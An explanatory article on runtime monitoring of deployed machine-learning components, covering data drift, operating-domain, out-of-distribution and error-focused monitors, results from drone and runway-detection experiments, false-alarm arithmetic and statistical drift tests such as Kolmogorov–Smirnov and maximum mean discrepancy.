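# Online monitoring of deployed machine-learning components

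## What does a runtime monitor watch, and why is testing before deployment not enough?

A machine-learning component of a larger system gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers fit a model to inputs paired with correct answers and build it into a product such as a quality-control camera or a runway detector on an aircraft. Before release, they test the model on examples kept out of training. A runtime monitor is a separate function that observes the component after release and accepts its output, rejects it or raises an alarm. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) classes such monitors as fault-tolerance mechanisms, which are safeguards meant to keep a system safe when one of its parts fails.

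Runtime monitoring is older than machine learning. An engineer can specify a machine's maximum speed and have a monitor enforce it. There is no comparable rule that engineers can write to check whether a model has read an image correctly, and if there were, there would be little need for a learned model. Monitors for learned components therefore rely largely on statistical patterns from the training data.

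A component f takes an input x, such as an image or a row of sensor readings, and returns a prediction f(x). The label y is the correct answer for x, so the component errs whenever f(x) ≠ y. The monitor compares live data with reference data, which come from conditions in which engineers know that the component works. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 sources, report that the reference is usually a stored sample of either the training data or recent production data. Recent production data are riskier because they may already contain the problem.

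In an invented example, a factory camera photographs 2,000 parts a day and a classifier labels each one sound or faulty. The classifier gets 2% of its predictions wrong, or 40 a day. A monitor that gives sample-wise verdicts would accept or reject each prediction before the part moves on. A monitor that gives batch-wise verdicts would compare 500 images at a time with the reference images and raise an alarm if the group no longer matched them.

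### Why a good test result can stop holding

A test on held-out examples estimates how often a component errs on data like its training data. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) measured what happens when the data change over time. They used 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors, dated 1905 to 2013, to train and test networks that predict each student's recorded sex. They trained each network on portraits from all years up to a cut-off, then tested it on held-out portraits from the cut-off period and on portraits from every later period. The best convolutional networks, a standard design for images, scored about 92.8% on portraits from the cut-off period and about 79% on later ones.

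The test score also did not predict how fast a network would lose accuracy. A plain network with no built-in treatment of image structure started at a poor 69.3% and lost only 7.1 points, while the most accurate designs lost nearly 14. These losses are averages over all later years, some of them decades away, and few products run unchanged for that long. Losses can also be smaller on other tasks. When Holzinger and Colletti had networks sort scientific abstracts into seven subjects, most lost only about three points on a 100-point measure of ranking quality. An operator who has only the test score cannot know whether to expect a large loss or a small one.

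Testing before deployment is not enough even if the data never change. Dario and colleagues ran a runway detector on 2,212 synthetic landing images with no added corruption and found errors on about 20% of them under a strict standard for locating the runway. The pilot can't use that error rate to tell which of tomorrow's images the detector will get wrong.

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of the case. They point out that evaluators mostly work in controlled settings, which cannot account for real-world dynamics. Monitoring after release, they argue, should confirm that a system works reliably in use, track unforeseen outputs, and find unexpected consequences of using it in a new context. Their main concern is generative AI, but the argument also applies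 to a classifier on a production line.

Ordinary software monitoring is not enough because it records measures such as crashes and response times, and a learned component can fail without affecting any of them. Naveed and colleagues call such failures silent: the system stays available and returns technically valid answers while the quality of its predictions falls.

The harm a wrong prediction can do depends on the system around it. A component with 99% accuracy still gets one prediction in a hundred wrong, but Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, argue from industrial experience that one such error seldom causes an accident, because safety engineers design out single points of failure. A component that keeps making errors is more dangerous, because other faults then have time to occur alongside them. This reasoning holds only where engineers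 have removed the single points of failure.

### Component, monitor and controller

In the layout that Kaakai and Raffi describe, the component and the monitor both receive the sensor data. The monitor also receives the component's output and, where the designers have built in probes, some of the component's internal states, such as the intermediate values that a network computes. Modules that estimate uncertainty or measure robustness can supply further signals. The monitor uses these inputs to produce a verdict, which Dario and colleagues write as m_f(x), with 0 for accept and 1 for reject.

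A controller, not the monitor, acts on the verdict. It uses the verdict and the prediction to issue what Kaakai and Raffi call the "safe output", following logic that depends on the application. In the invented factory, the controller might pass an accepted prediction to the sorting arm, but send the part to a human inspector if the monitor rejects the prediction. A slower offline function stores operational data, computes metrics on them, checks for drift and adjusts the monitor's settings.

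Kaakai and Raffi add a design rule that the monitor and the component should not share a failure mode, which is hard to achieve. A monitor that reads the network's internal values nearly breaks this rule, because a disturbance that distorts those values may also distort the monitor's verdict.

One runtime monitor was applied to a weld-inspection model at the carmaker Renault. Previously, a human operator had judged every rear-axle weld from photographs on a screen, and because nearly all welds are good, the operator's attention was likely to slip. Renault built a classifier to assist the operator. The monitor treats this classifier as a black box and checks the brightness and blur of each incoming photograph.

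### How the data can change

Let P(x, y) be the joint distribution of the data, which describes how often each input occurs together with each correct answer. It splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

The first factor describes how common each input is, and the second describes how likely each answer is for a given input. Drift is any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and answers.

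Under **covariate shift**, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same after dark, but the model has seen few pedestrians at night. Whether its accuracy suffers depends on how well it happened to learn P(y | x) for night images.

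Under **concept drift**, P(y | x) changes. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a data-evaluation library, mentions new labelling standards as one cause. Suppose the factory's customer tightens the limit on scratches. A part that used to count as sound may now be faulty, even though its photograph looks the same. If P(x) has not changed, comparing inputs cannot reveal the drift.

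**Label shift** is a change in how often each correct answer occurs. To describe it, we split the joint distribution the other way, as P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y). P(y) changes, while P(x | y), the appearance of each class, stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor that hospital staff train in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. It flags about that share of X-rays for months, then 5% in January. More people have pneumonia, but it looks the same on an X-ray as before.

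Label shift also changes P(y | x), so a model that isn't updated makes errors. Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of all other patients cough (both rates are invented). When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, the probability that a coughing patient has it is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0999), or less than 1%. When 5% have it, the probability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. A model that still relies on the 0.1% rate will miss cases.

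Not all papers use these terms as defined here. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in P(x, y), which would include the night-time camera example. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for any change in P(x), and "pure covariate drift" only when P(y | x) does not change. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class, which is more than a change in the proportions of known classes.

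A monitor often cannot tell the types of shift apart. If more X-rays show cloudy lungs, pneumonia may have become more common, or the hospital may now treat older patients. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, the data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Telling them apart also takes knowledge of how the data arise. Lipton and colleagues repeat guidance from earlier work that label shift is the natural assumption when the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the answer.

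Holzinger and Colletti warn, as does DataEval, that the types of shift tend to occur together in practice. The operator more urgently needs to know whether a shift is harmful, meaning that it raises the component's error rate beyond a stated tolerance, and the three definitions are not enough to determine that.

A glove on the factory's conveyor belt causes a different problem. It produces one anomalous input, and the next photograph is normal again. The distribution of parts has not changed, and a test on the whole batch may well pass because 499 ordinary images outweigh the anomalous one. Conversely, if the lighting fades a little, every photograph may look acceptable by itself even though the batch as a whole has clearly shifted.

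Broken sensors and data feeds fit the scheme badly. Hodge and colleagues' causes of covariate shift include a camera that produces blurred images and a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. Both change P(x), but the unit mix-up also changes what a recorded "20" implies, so P(y | x) changes too, although nothing in the outside world has changed. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, separate such data-quality faults, along with missing values and wrong formats, from drift. This is better for an operator because the remedy is to repair the feed, and retraining the model on corrupted data would build the fault into it.

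### Watching for error without labels

A monitor needs correct labels to compute the error rate, the most obvious thing to watch. A factory does not have the correct label for every part at the moment of inspection, which is why it uses a classifier. In production, labels "arrive late, never, or are removed by corrective action", as Naveed and colleagues summarise the complaint in the 2026 review. For example, if workers scrap every part that the classifier labels faulty, nobody finds out which of those parts were sound.

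Most monitors therefore watch a substitute for error: the distribution of inputs, the mix of predictions, the network's internal values or its confidence scores. A substitute can change even when accuracy does not. The jump from 0.1% to 5% in the pneumonia example can be detected without labels, but an epidemic could explain it as well as a defective scanner could.

The monitor computes a score from the substitute and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Kaakai and Raffi set the brightness limits for the Renault monitor by using altered images to find the levels at which the classifier's performance dropped sharply. LNE, a French testing and certification body, then evaluated the brightness and blur checks on 11,000 images. The checks caught between 90% and 100% of the badly degraded images, but between a fifth and a third of all alarms fell on images with little or no degradation.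 These figures measure only the detection of degraded images. LNE did not count how many of the welds misread by the classifier were caught by the monitor, which is the figure a carmaker would want.

Where labels do exist, as in a trial, four outcomes are possible for each input. Suppose the monitor in the invented factory rejects half of the wrong predictions and 5% of the right ones. One day then looks like this:

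| | Prediction right (1,960) | Prediction wrong (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor accepts | 1,862 | 20 missed detections |
| Monitor rejects | 98 false alarms | 20 errors caught |

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that set off an alarm, here 98 out of 1,960, or 5%. Even at that rate, 98 of the day's 118 alarms are false. Engineers who get too many false alarms start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Dario and colleagues divide by all inputs rather than only the harmless ones. Their "residual hazard" is the share of inputs on which the monitor accepts a wrong prediction, here 1%, and their "availability cost" is the share on which it rejects a correct one, here 4.9%. A stricter threshold lowers the residual hazard and raises the availability cost.

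An alarm about a batch is false when the inputs, taken as a group, are harmless. Detection delay also matters. It is the time, or the number of inputs, between the start of a problem and the alarm. If the factory's lamp begins to fail just as a new batch starts, a batch-wise monitor cannot detect the problem until 500 images have passed, a quarter of the day's work. If the alarm comes only after the second batch, 1,000 parts have passed under the failing lamp.

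## How does a monitor judge a single input, and how many errors does it catch?

A sample-wise monitor accepts or rejects each input without waiting for the next. It can base its verdict on the conditions in which the component is working, on the input itself, or on what the component computes from the input. Dario and colleagues sort monitors into three kinds by which inputs each should reject. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor rejects inputs from outside the specified operating conditions for which engineers designed the component. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rejects inputs unlike those drawn from the training distribution. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor rejects inputs that the monitored model gets wrong, whether or not they look unusual.

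Only OMS is defined in terms of error. ODD and OOD monitors assume that a component makes most of its mistakes on inputs it was not designed for or trained on.

### Rules on operating conditions

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares measured quantities with fixed limits, much as a speed limiter does. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for a drone that stood in for an air taxi. The monitored component is a neural network that detects people on the landing site in pictures from a downward-facing camera. If it detects anyone, the aircraft must not land.

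The drone had to fly between 20 and 50 metres above the ground, at no more than 10 metres per second, with the camera within 10° of vertical, and inside a geofence, a virtual boundary on the test airfield. The team set these limits because a person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed blurs the picture, a tilted camera changes a person's outline, and trees, cars and houses come into view outside the airfield. It based the limits on its training data and engineering judgement. The positioning system gives altitude relative to a mathematical model of the Earth's shape, so the monitor subtracts the terrain elevation, which it reads from a stored map, to get the height above ground.

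Torens and colleagues made twelve flights, eleven of them over mannequins and some deliberately outside the limits, and labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand. Across all the labelled images, 74% of the network's detections were correct (precision) and it found 51% of the mannequins (recall). On the images within the limits, precision was 96% and recall was 87%.

That is a large improvement, but the flight plan made it easier to achieve because it included gross violations of the limits, with one flight at 80 metres and two with the camera tilted by 45°. The team doesn't report how many of the 587 images the rules removed, so we can't weigh the improvement against the images lost. The network still missed 13% of the mannequins when every condition was within limits. A missed person is the most dangerous error for a landing aircraft, and no rule about height or speed can catch these cases.

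An ODD monitor also needs a sensor for every condition in its rules. The ODD that Dario and colleagues wrote for their runway detector requires clear daylight and no fog or rain, but their images came without weather records, so their monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude.

### Statistics of the input

On the last flight, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens. The planned height, speed and camera angle were all within limits, and none of those rules concerns a blurred picture. To detect such faults, the team's OOD monitor computes four numbers from each image, all between 0 and 1:

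- **Brightness** is the average grey value after conversion to greyscale, divided by the maximum of 255.
- **Saturation**, the vividness of the colours, is the average of the image's saturation channel, again divided by 255.
- **Entropy** stands in for contrast. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, then H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i). The monitor divides H by 8, its maximum for 256 grey values. A uniformly grey image scores 0, and an image that uses all 256 values equally scores 1.
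- **Edges** is the share of pixels at which a Laplace filter, which responds to sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, gives a value of at least about 25.

Engineers compute the four numbers for every training image. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the values of each property. They then choose cut-offs in the tails of each curve, beyond which there are too few training images to justify trusting the network. In operation, the monitor computes these numbers for each new image and rejects the image if any of them lies beyond its cut-off.

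The choice of cut-offs sets a minimum false-alarm rate. If each property's cut-offs exclude 1% of the training images, a monitor that rejects an image for failing any one of the four checks will reject up to 4% of the training images, which are ordinary by definition. Four separate checks also miss unusual combinations. For example, having few edges may be normal for a dark image but strange for a bright one, even when neither value is extreme by itself. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data, taking into account how the properties vary together.

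The tape had almost no effect on brightness, saturation or entropy. Only the edge values differed clearly. The highest value with tape was 0.01 and the lowest without it was 0.1, so any threshold in between separates the two groups completely. This comparison was made after the flight, on one artificial defect, but it shows why engineers watch several properties, since they can't know in advance which one a fault will alter.

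None of the four describes what is in the picture. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a literature survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network whose fixed list of classes does not include dogs. Any answer the network gives will be wrong, yet a dog barely changes the brightness of a street scene. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), describes new classes of this kind as the main target of OOD detection research. Two products sold as OOD detectors may therefore detect different things, such as fog in one case and unfamiliar objects in the other. To recognise unfamiliar content, some engineers use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the training data contained nothing similar.

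### What the network computes

The third source of evidence is the component itself. Dario and colleagues count any method that uses a model's internal values or outputs as an OMS monitor, including many that their inventors called OOD detectors, because a strange internal value can come from either a strange input or the model's error on an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot tell which. The category includes confidence thresholds, ensembles of models, and consistency checks, such as checking whether an object vanishes between video frames. The methods below use internal values.

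*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) introduced **box abstraction**. A network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers. Layers near the output tend to give similar numbers for images of the same class. To build the monitor, engineers run the training images through the trained network and record the numbers at one of these layers for each image the network classifies correctly. For each class, they then find the lowest and highest values at each position in the list, and these limits form a box.

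In the paper's example, a layer outputs two numbers. Five training inputs of one class give (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), so the box for that class runs from 0 to 0.04 in the first number and from 0.27 to 0.39 in the second. When the network assigns a new input to this class, the monitor accepts the prediction if the layer outputs (0.03, 0.35) and rejects it if the layer outputs (0.35, 0.50). The second point lies inside the other class's box, but the monitor checks only the box of the predicted class.

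A single box around scattered points contains much empty space, so Henzinger and colleagues first sort each class's points into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. Engineers can also enlarge the boxes, which reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. On handwritten digits, with five classes known to the network and five unknown, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms. The check takes under a millisecond per input on a laptop.

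Falling inside a box is only weak evidence that a prediction is right. The corner (0.04, 0.39) is inside the example box although no training input came near it, and a wrong prediction can fall there as easily as a right one. A few misclassified training images can also make a box much larger. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports that leaving these images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with hardly any loss of precision.

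**Distance in feature space** replaces the box with a continuous score. Let e(x) be the list of numbers, or features, that the network computes for input x just before its final layer. Let μ_c be the average of these features over training inputs of class c, and let Σ be their covariance matrix, which records how widely they spread and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

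d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

The monitor rejects x if d(x) exceeds a threshold. The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and an input differs from the mean by 1 in each, the first feature adds (1/2)² = 0.25 to the distance and the second adds (1/0.5)² = 4.

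The method fails when training has not required the network to learn the features that would reveal the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, which it could only misclassify because it had no dog class. The distance score reached an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Training had not rewarded the network for telling cats from dogs, and the two overlapped in its features.

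A bigger network doesn't necessarily solve this. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on the large ImageNet collection and gave a separate classifier their features for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real monitor has. Even that classifier could not cleanly separate the harder sets. The distance worked better, by more than 10 percentage points on average, when they restricted it to the features that best distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images. But the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image made the monitor worse on others, and an engineer doesn't know which kind will turn up.

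In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) propose checking for the features a model relies on. Their model locates the four corners of a runway. It divides an image into 256 patches and computes a list of 384 numbers for each. The researchers used dictionary learning to find 512 recurring patterns and approximate each list as a sum of up to eight of them.

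Some patterns concern runways, and others concern the style of the picture. The images came from one flight simulator and three sources of satellite-type imagery. A pattern counted as content if it was active about equally often in all four, and as style if it was concentrated in some of them. About 82% of the weight in the model's final step was on content patterns. For a new image, the monitor lists the active patterns and adds up positive weights for those on a short list. It rejects the prediction if there are not enough of them.

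The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 using only 34 of the 512 patterns, but the task was easy. It had to reject crops with all four runway corners outside the frame, so the result shows that it can detect when the runway is missing. Valentin and colleagues call such inputs "out-of-model-scope". The term has a broader meaning here, because a model can also misplace the corners of a clearly visible runway. Half of their test images had an average corner error above 1.9 pixels, and they warn that errors above two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. They did not test whether the monitor flags images with such errors.

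### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

Li and colleagues object that common detectors don't really establish whether an input is out of distribution. Guérin and colleagues raise the more basic objection that even an operator who knew this perfectly would not know whether the prediction was wrong.

The scope of a model f is the set of inputs on which f gives the right answer. An ideal monitor would accept exactly these inputs, whereas an ideal out-of-distribution (OOD) detector accepts the inputs that belong to the training distribution. Even an ideal OOD detector can therefore reject a correct prediction on an input from outside that distribution, or accept a wrong prediction on an input from within it.

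It is also unclear when an input counts as "unusual". Guérin and colleagues brightened the test photographs of a ten-class benchmark in steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After the first step, the network still classified four in five images correctly, though one could already call those images out of distribution. Whether a prediction is correct is much clearer, at least where labels exist.

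To measure the gap, the researchers paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unusual images: three with unknown classes, three with degraded pictures and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. With two network designs, this gave 54 test cases. Because the researchers knew which set each image came from, they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector and count how many of the network's errors it caught.

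In most cases with unknown classes, the flawless detector missed more than 7% of the errors. When the unusual images were degraded pictures or attacks, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct predictions.

Even these figures probably make OOD detection look better than it is, because the result depends on how many unusual images the test contains. Suppose a classifier gets 6% of 10,000 ordinary images wrong, and a tester adds 10,000 images of unknown classes, which the classifier gets wrong by definition. A perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. If the tester adds only 100 such images, the detector catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%. A production line where unknown objects are rare is much closer to the second case.

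Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether the monitors were judged on catching errors or on catching unusual inputs. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out in the same way at catching unusual inputs. An engineer who picks a monitor from published out-of-distribution (OOD) scores may therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

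A perfect OMS monitor is still unattainable. If a component chooses between two classes, a monitor that recognised every error could correct each one by switching the answer, and the two together would never be wrong. OMS is better understood as a standard for scoring monitors. Unusual inputs still matter in that scoring. Ferreira and colleagues, who include Guérin, agree that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, but want tests to cover each kind of threat separately, because a monitor that copes with sensor noise may be useless against new objects.

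### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor on one component and scored them against that component's errors. The component draws a rectangle around the runway in images taken during landing. The images come from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches. The researchers used only its synthetic images, which were generated with Google Earth Studio.

The researchers defined the ODD mainly as a cone of permitted approaches. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and descend at an angle of 2.2° to 3.8°, with limits on its sideways angle, roll, pitch and yaw. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (64%) met these limits, and the researchers discarded the rest. They trained on images of 22 runways and tuned on images of five others, because pictures of the same runway are too alike for a fair check. The 2,212 test images show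 another 79 runways, and some of these images lie outside the cone.

The model is YOLOv5-n, a small version of a widely used object detector. The researchers accept a detection only if the overlap between its rectangle and the true one is at least 70% of the area that the two cover together, where 50% is usual. If the model misses the runway or draws a false rectangle, the whole image counts as an error. By this standard 20.2% of the test images led to errors. (The recall they report, 78.1%, implies a little more, because each image contains exactly one runway.)

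The monitors work in series. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's recorded position and attitude against the cone. The OOD monitor then applies the four image statistics of Torens and colleagues. If both accept the input, the model runs, and a box monitor checks the internal values behind each detection. This last check may not cover images in which the model finds no runway, since they have no detection to check.

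The three metrics come from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), and each is a share of the total number of images. Safety Gain is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the prediction. Residual Hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the prediction. Availability Cost is the share on which the model is right and the monitor rejects the prediction. The last two also appeared in the invented factory example.

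Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the error rate without a monitor. The last column in the results below is an additional calculation from the published figures. It divides the Residual Hazard by the share of images accepted, which gives the error rate among the predictions a pilot would receive.

| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Errors among accepted images |
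|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut the Residual Hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%, but they wrongly rejected 31.1% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains.

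The last column shows that 17.7% of the predictions accepted by all three monitors and passed to the pilot would still be wrong, against 20.2% with no monitor. Together the monitors reject about 41% of the images. Rejecting the same number at random would leave a Residual Hazard of about 12%, not much worse than the monitors' 10.5%. The gains from random rejection would also nearly add up, so the near-sum is weak evidence that the monitors catch different kinds of error. The model was wrong on 20% of all the test images, and only the OMS monitor did clearly better than chance at picking these out. The model was wrong on 38% of the images OMS rejected, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor.

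The ODD rules helped much less here than they did for the drone, possibly because the images outside the landing cone were no harder than the rest, whereas the drone's violations changed the images drastically. The researchers deliberately chose a simple OOD method to illustrate the principle, so a better one might well score higher.

Their second test suited the OOD monitor better. They degraded the same 2,212 images with five corruptions (brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise), each at three levels of severity. The corruptions left the aircraft's recorded position unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect them. A selection of the results, again as shares of all images:

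| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | Errors caught by OOD | Right predictions rejected by OOD | Errors caught by OMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, small | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% |
| Noise, large | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% |
| Brightness, large | 60.5% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 20.4% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 42.1% | 57.9% | 9.4% |
| Fog, small | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% |

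The OOD monitor caught most of the errors at 11 of the 15 settings. At five of those 11 it caught them by rejecting every image, and under small noise it rejected 99.8% of images. Rejecting everything is right under large noise, because the model gets four in five images wrong. But the model still gets two thirds of images right under small noise, and the monitor rejects almost all of those too. Dario and colleagues accept this because they consider such corruptions rare in practice.

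Frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, is more worrying because at medium severity it nearly doubled the model's error rate, yet the OOD monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors. Evidently, an image can have ordinary brightness, saturation, entropy and edges and still be much more likely to cause an error.

The OMS monitor caught at most about a third of the errors at any setting, and 6% under large noise. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the model's internal values, which the corruption also disturbs. They recommend using an OOD monitor first to remove plainly corrupted images, then an OMS monitor for finer decisions on the rest. They also state that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical systems.

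### Alarms when errors are rare

In the runway test, the component was wrong on one clean image in five. Most components in service are wrong less often, so for a monitor with the same detection and false-alarm rates, a smaller share of alarms would correspond to real errors.

The classifier in the invented factory gets 40 of its 2,000 daily predictions wrong. A monitor much better than the runway detector's, which catches 80% of errors with a false alarm rate of 10%, would catch 32 of those 40 errors. It would also reject 196 of the 1,960 correct predictions. The inspector would therefore answer 228 alarms a day, and only 32 of them, or 14%, would concern a real error.

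In general, let π be the component's error rate, r the share of errors that the monitor catches and a the false alarm rate. Then

share of alarms that are true = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a)

If the error rate were 20%, as on the runway images, 67% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. If the factory's engineers improved the classifier until it erred on only 0.2% of parts, the share of true alarms would fall to 1.6%, because the monitor would catch fewer errors but still reject about as many correct predictions. To make half of the alarms true at the present error rate of 2%, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to about 1.6% without catching fewer errors.

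## How does a monitor detect drift in a batch?

To detect a gradual change, such as the fading lamp in the invented factory, a batch-wise monitor compares the live batch with the reference data using a two-sample test. This is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution, and neither set needs labels.

Two random samples from the same distribution differ a little by chance. The test therefore measures the difference as a single number and computes a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing has changed. At the usual 5% level, the monitor raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05. About one in twenty batches without drift will trigger a false alarm, and these alarms add up when the monitor tests continuously.

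### Two measures of difference

The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test** works on one number per input, such as the brightness of a photograph. Let F_ref(z) be the share of reference values at or below z, and F_live(z) the same share for the live batch. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any value of z:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_live(z)|

For example, if 30% of the reference photographs and 42% of the live ones have a brightness of 0.4 or less, the gap at 0.4 is 0.12, so D is at least 0.12. D ranges from 0 to 1.

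The gap that counts as significant depends on the number of values. With n reference values and m live ones, the standard approximation for the threshold at the 5% level is

D* ≈ 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

With 10,000 reference values, the threshold is about 0.19 for a batch of 50, 0.062 for a batch of 500 and 0.015 for a batch of 50,000. A brightness gap of 0.12 would trigger an alarm in the two larger batches but not in the smallest. The monitor therefore misses real shifts when batches are small and flags trivial shifts when they are very large.

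The **maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares whole lists of numbers at once. It needs a kernel k(a, b), a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they grow further apart. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, used k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), where σ is the median distance between points in the two samples. If x and x′ are different reference inputs, and y and y′ are different live inputs, then

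MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The first two averages measure how similar the inputs are within each set, and the third measures how similar they are across the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, a live input resembles a reference input as much as it resembles another live input, and MMD² is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each set and 0.55 across them, MMD² is 0.10.

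The monitor runs a permutation test to find out whether 0.10 is large. It pools the two sets, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and computes MMD² again. It repeats this several hundred times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD² of at least 0.10. The test takes a lot of computing because each MMD² involves every pair of inputs.

MMD can detect changes that KS tests on individual features miss. Suppose the factory's bright photographs used to be sharp and its dark ones blurred, but now the bright ones are blurred and the dark ones sharp. If the proportion of bright photographs and the proportion of sharp ones are the same as before, a KS test on brightness and another on sharpness will both miss the change.

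### Comparing the model's outputs

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. A monitor that ran a KS test on each would have 3,072 chances of a false alarm. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a test would raise an alarm only if its p-value were below 0.05/3,072, or about 0.000016. MMD needs only one test, but it becomes less able to detect a real shift as the number of dimensions grows. Engineers therefore first reduce each image to a short list of numbers, for instance with a random projection or the compressed middle layer of an autoencoder.

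**Black-box shift detection** uses the outputs of the deployed classifier as the short list. Lipton and colleagues designed it for label shift, in which only the proportions of the classes change. Suppose the factory's classifier flags 80% of faulty parts and 1% of sound ones. If π is the share of parts that are faulty, the share that the classifier flags is

0.8π + 0.01(1 − π) = 0.01 + 0.79π

Any change in π changes this share, so the monitor can track the predictions instead of the correct answers. This works even if the classifier is biased or fairly inaccurate. It fails if the classifier flags faulty and sound parts at the same rate, because the share then doesn't depend on π. With more than two classes, the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class, must be invertible. Engineers can check this before release. Every class in the live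 data must also occur in the training data.

Rabanser and colleagues tried the method on many other kinds of shift. They compared the classifier's scores for each class as well as its final choices. For a model with ten classes, the procedure with scores is as follows:

1. Run the model on the reference images and store its ten class scores for each image.
2. Collect the ten scores that the model computes for each image in the live batch.
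3. For each class, run a KS test that compares the live scores with the reference scores.
4. Raise an alarm if the smallest of the ten p-values is below 0.05/10 = 0.005.

With 10,000 reference images and a batch of 500, the correction raises the KS threshold from 0.062 to about 0.079.

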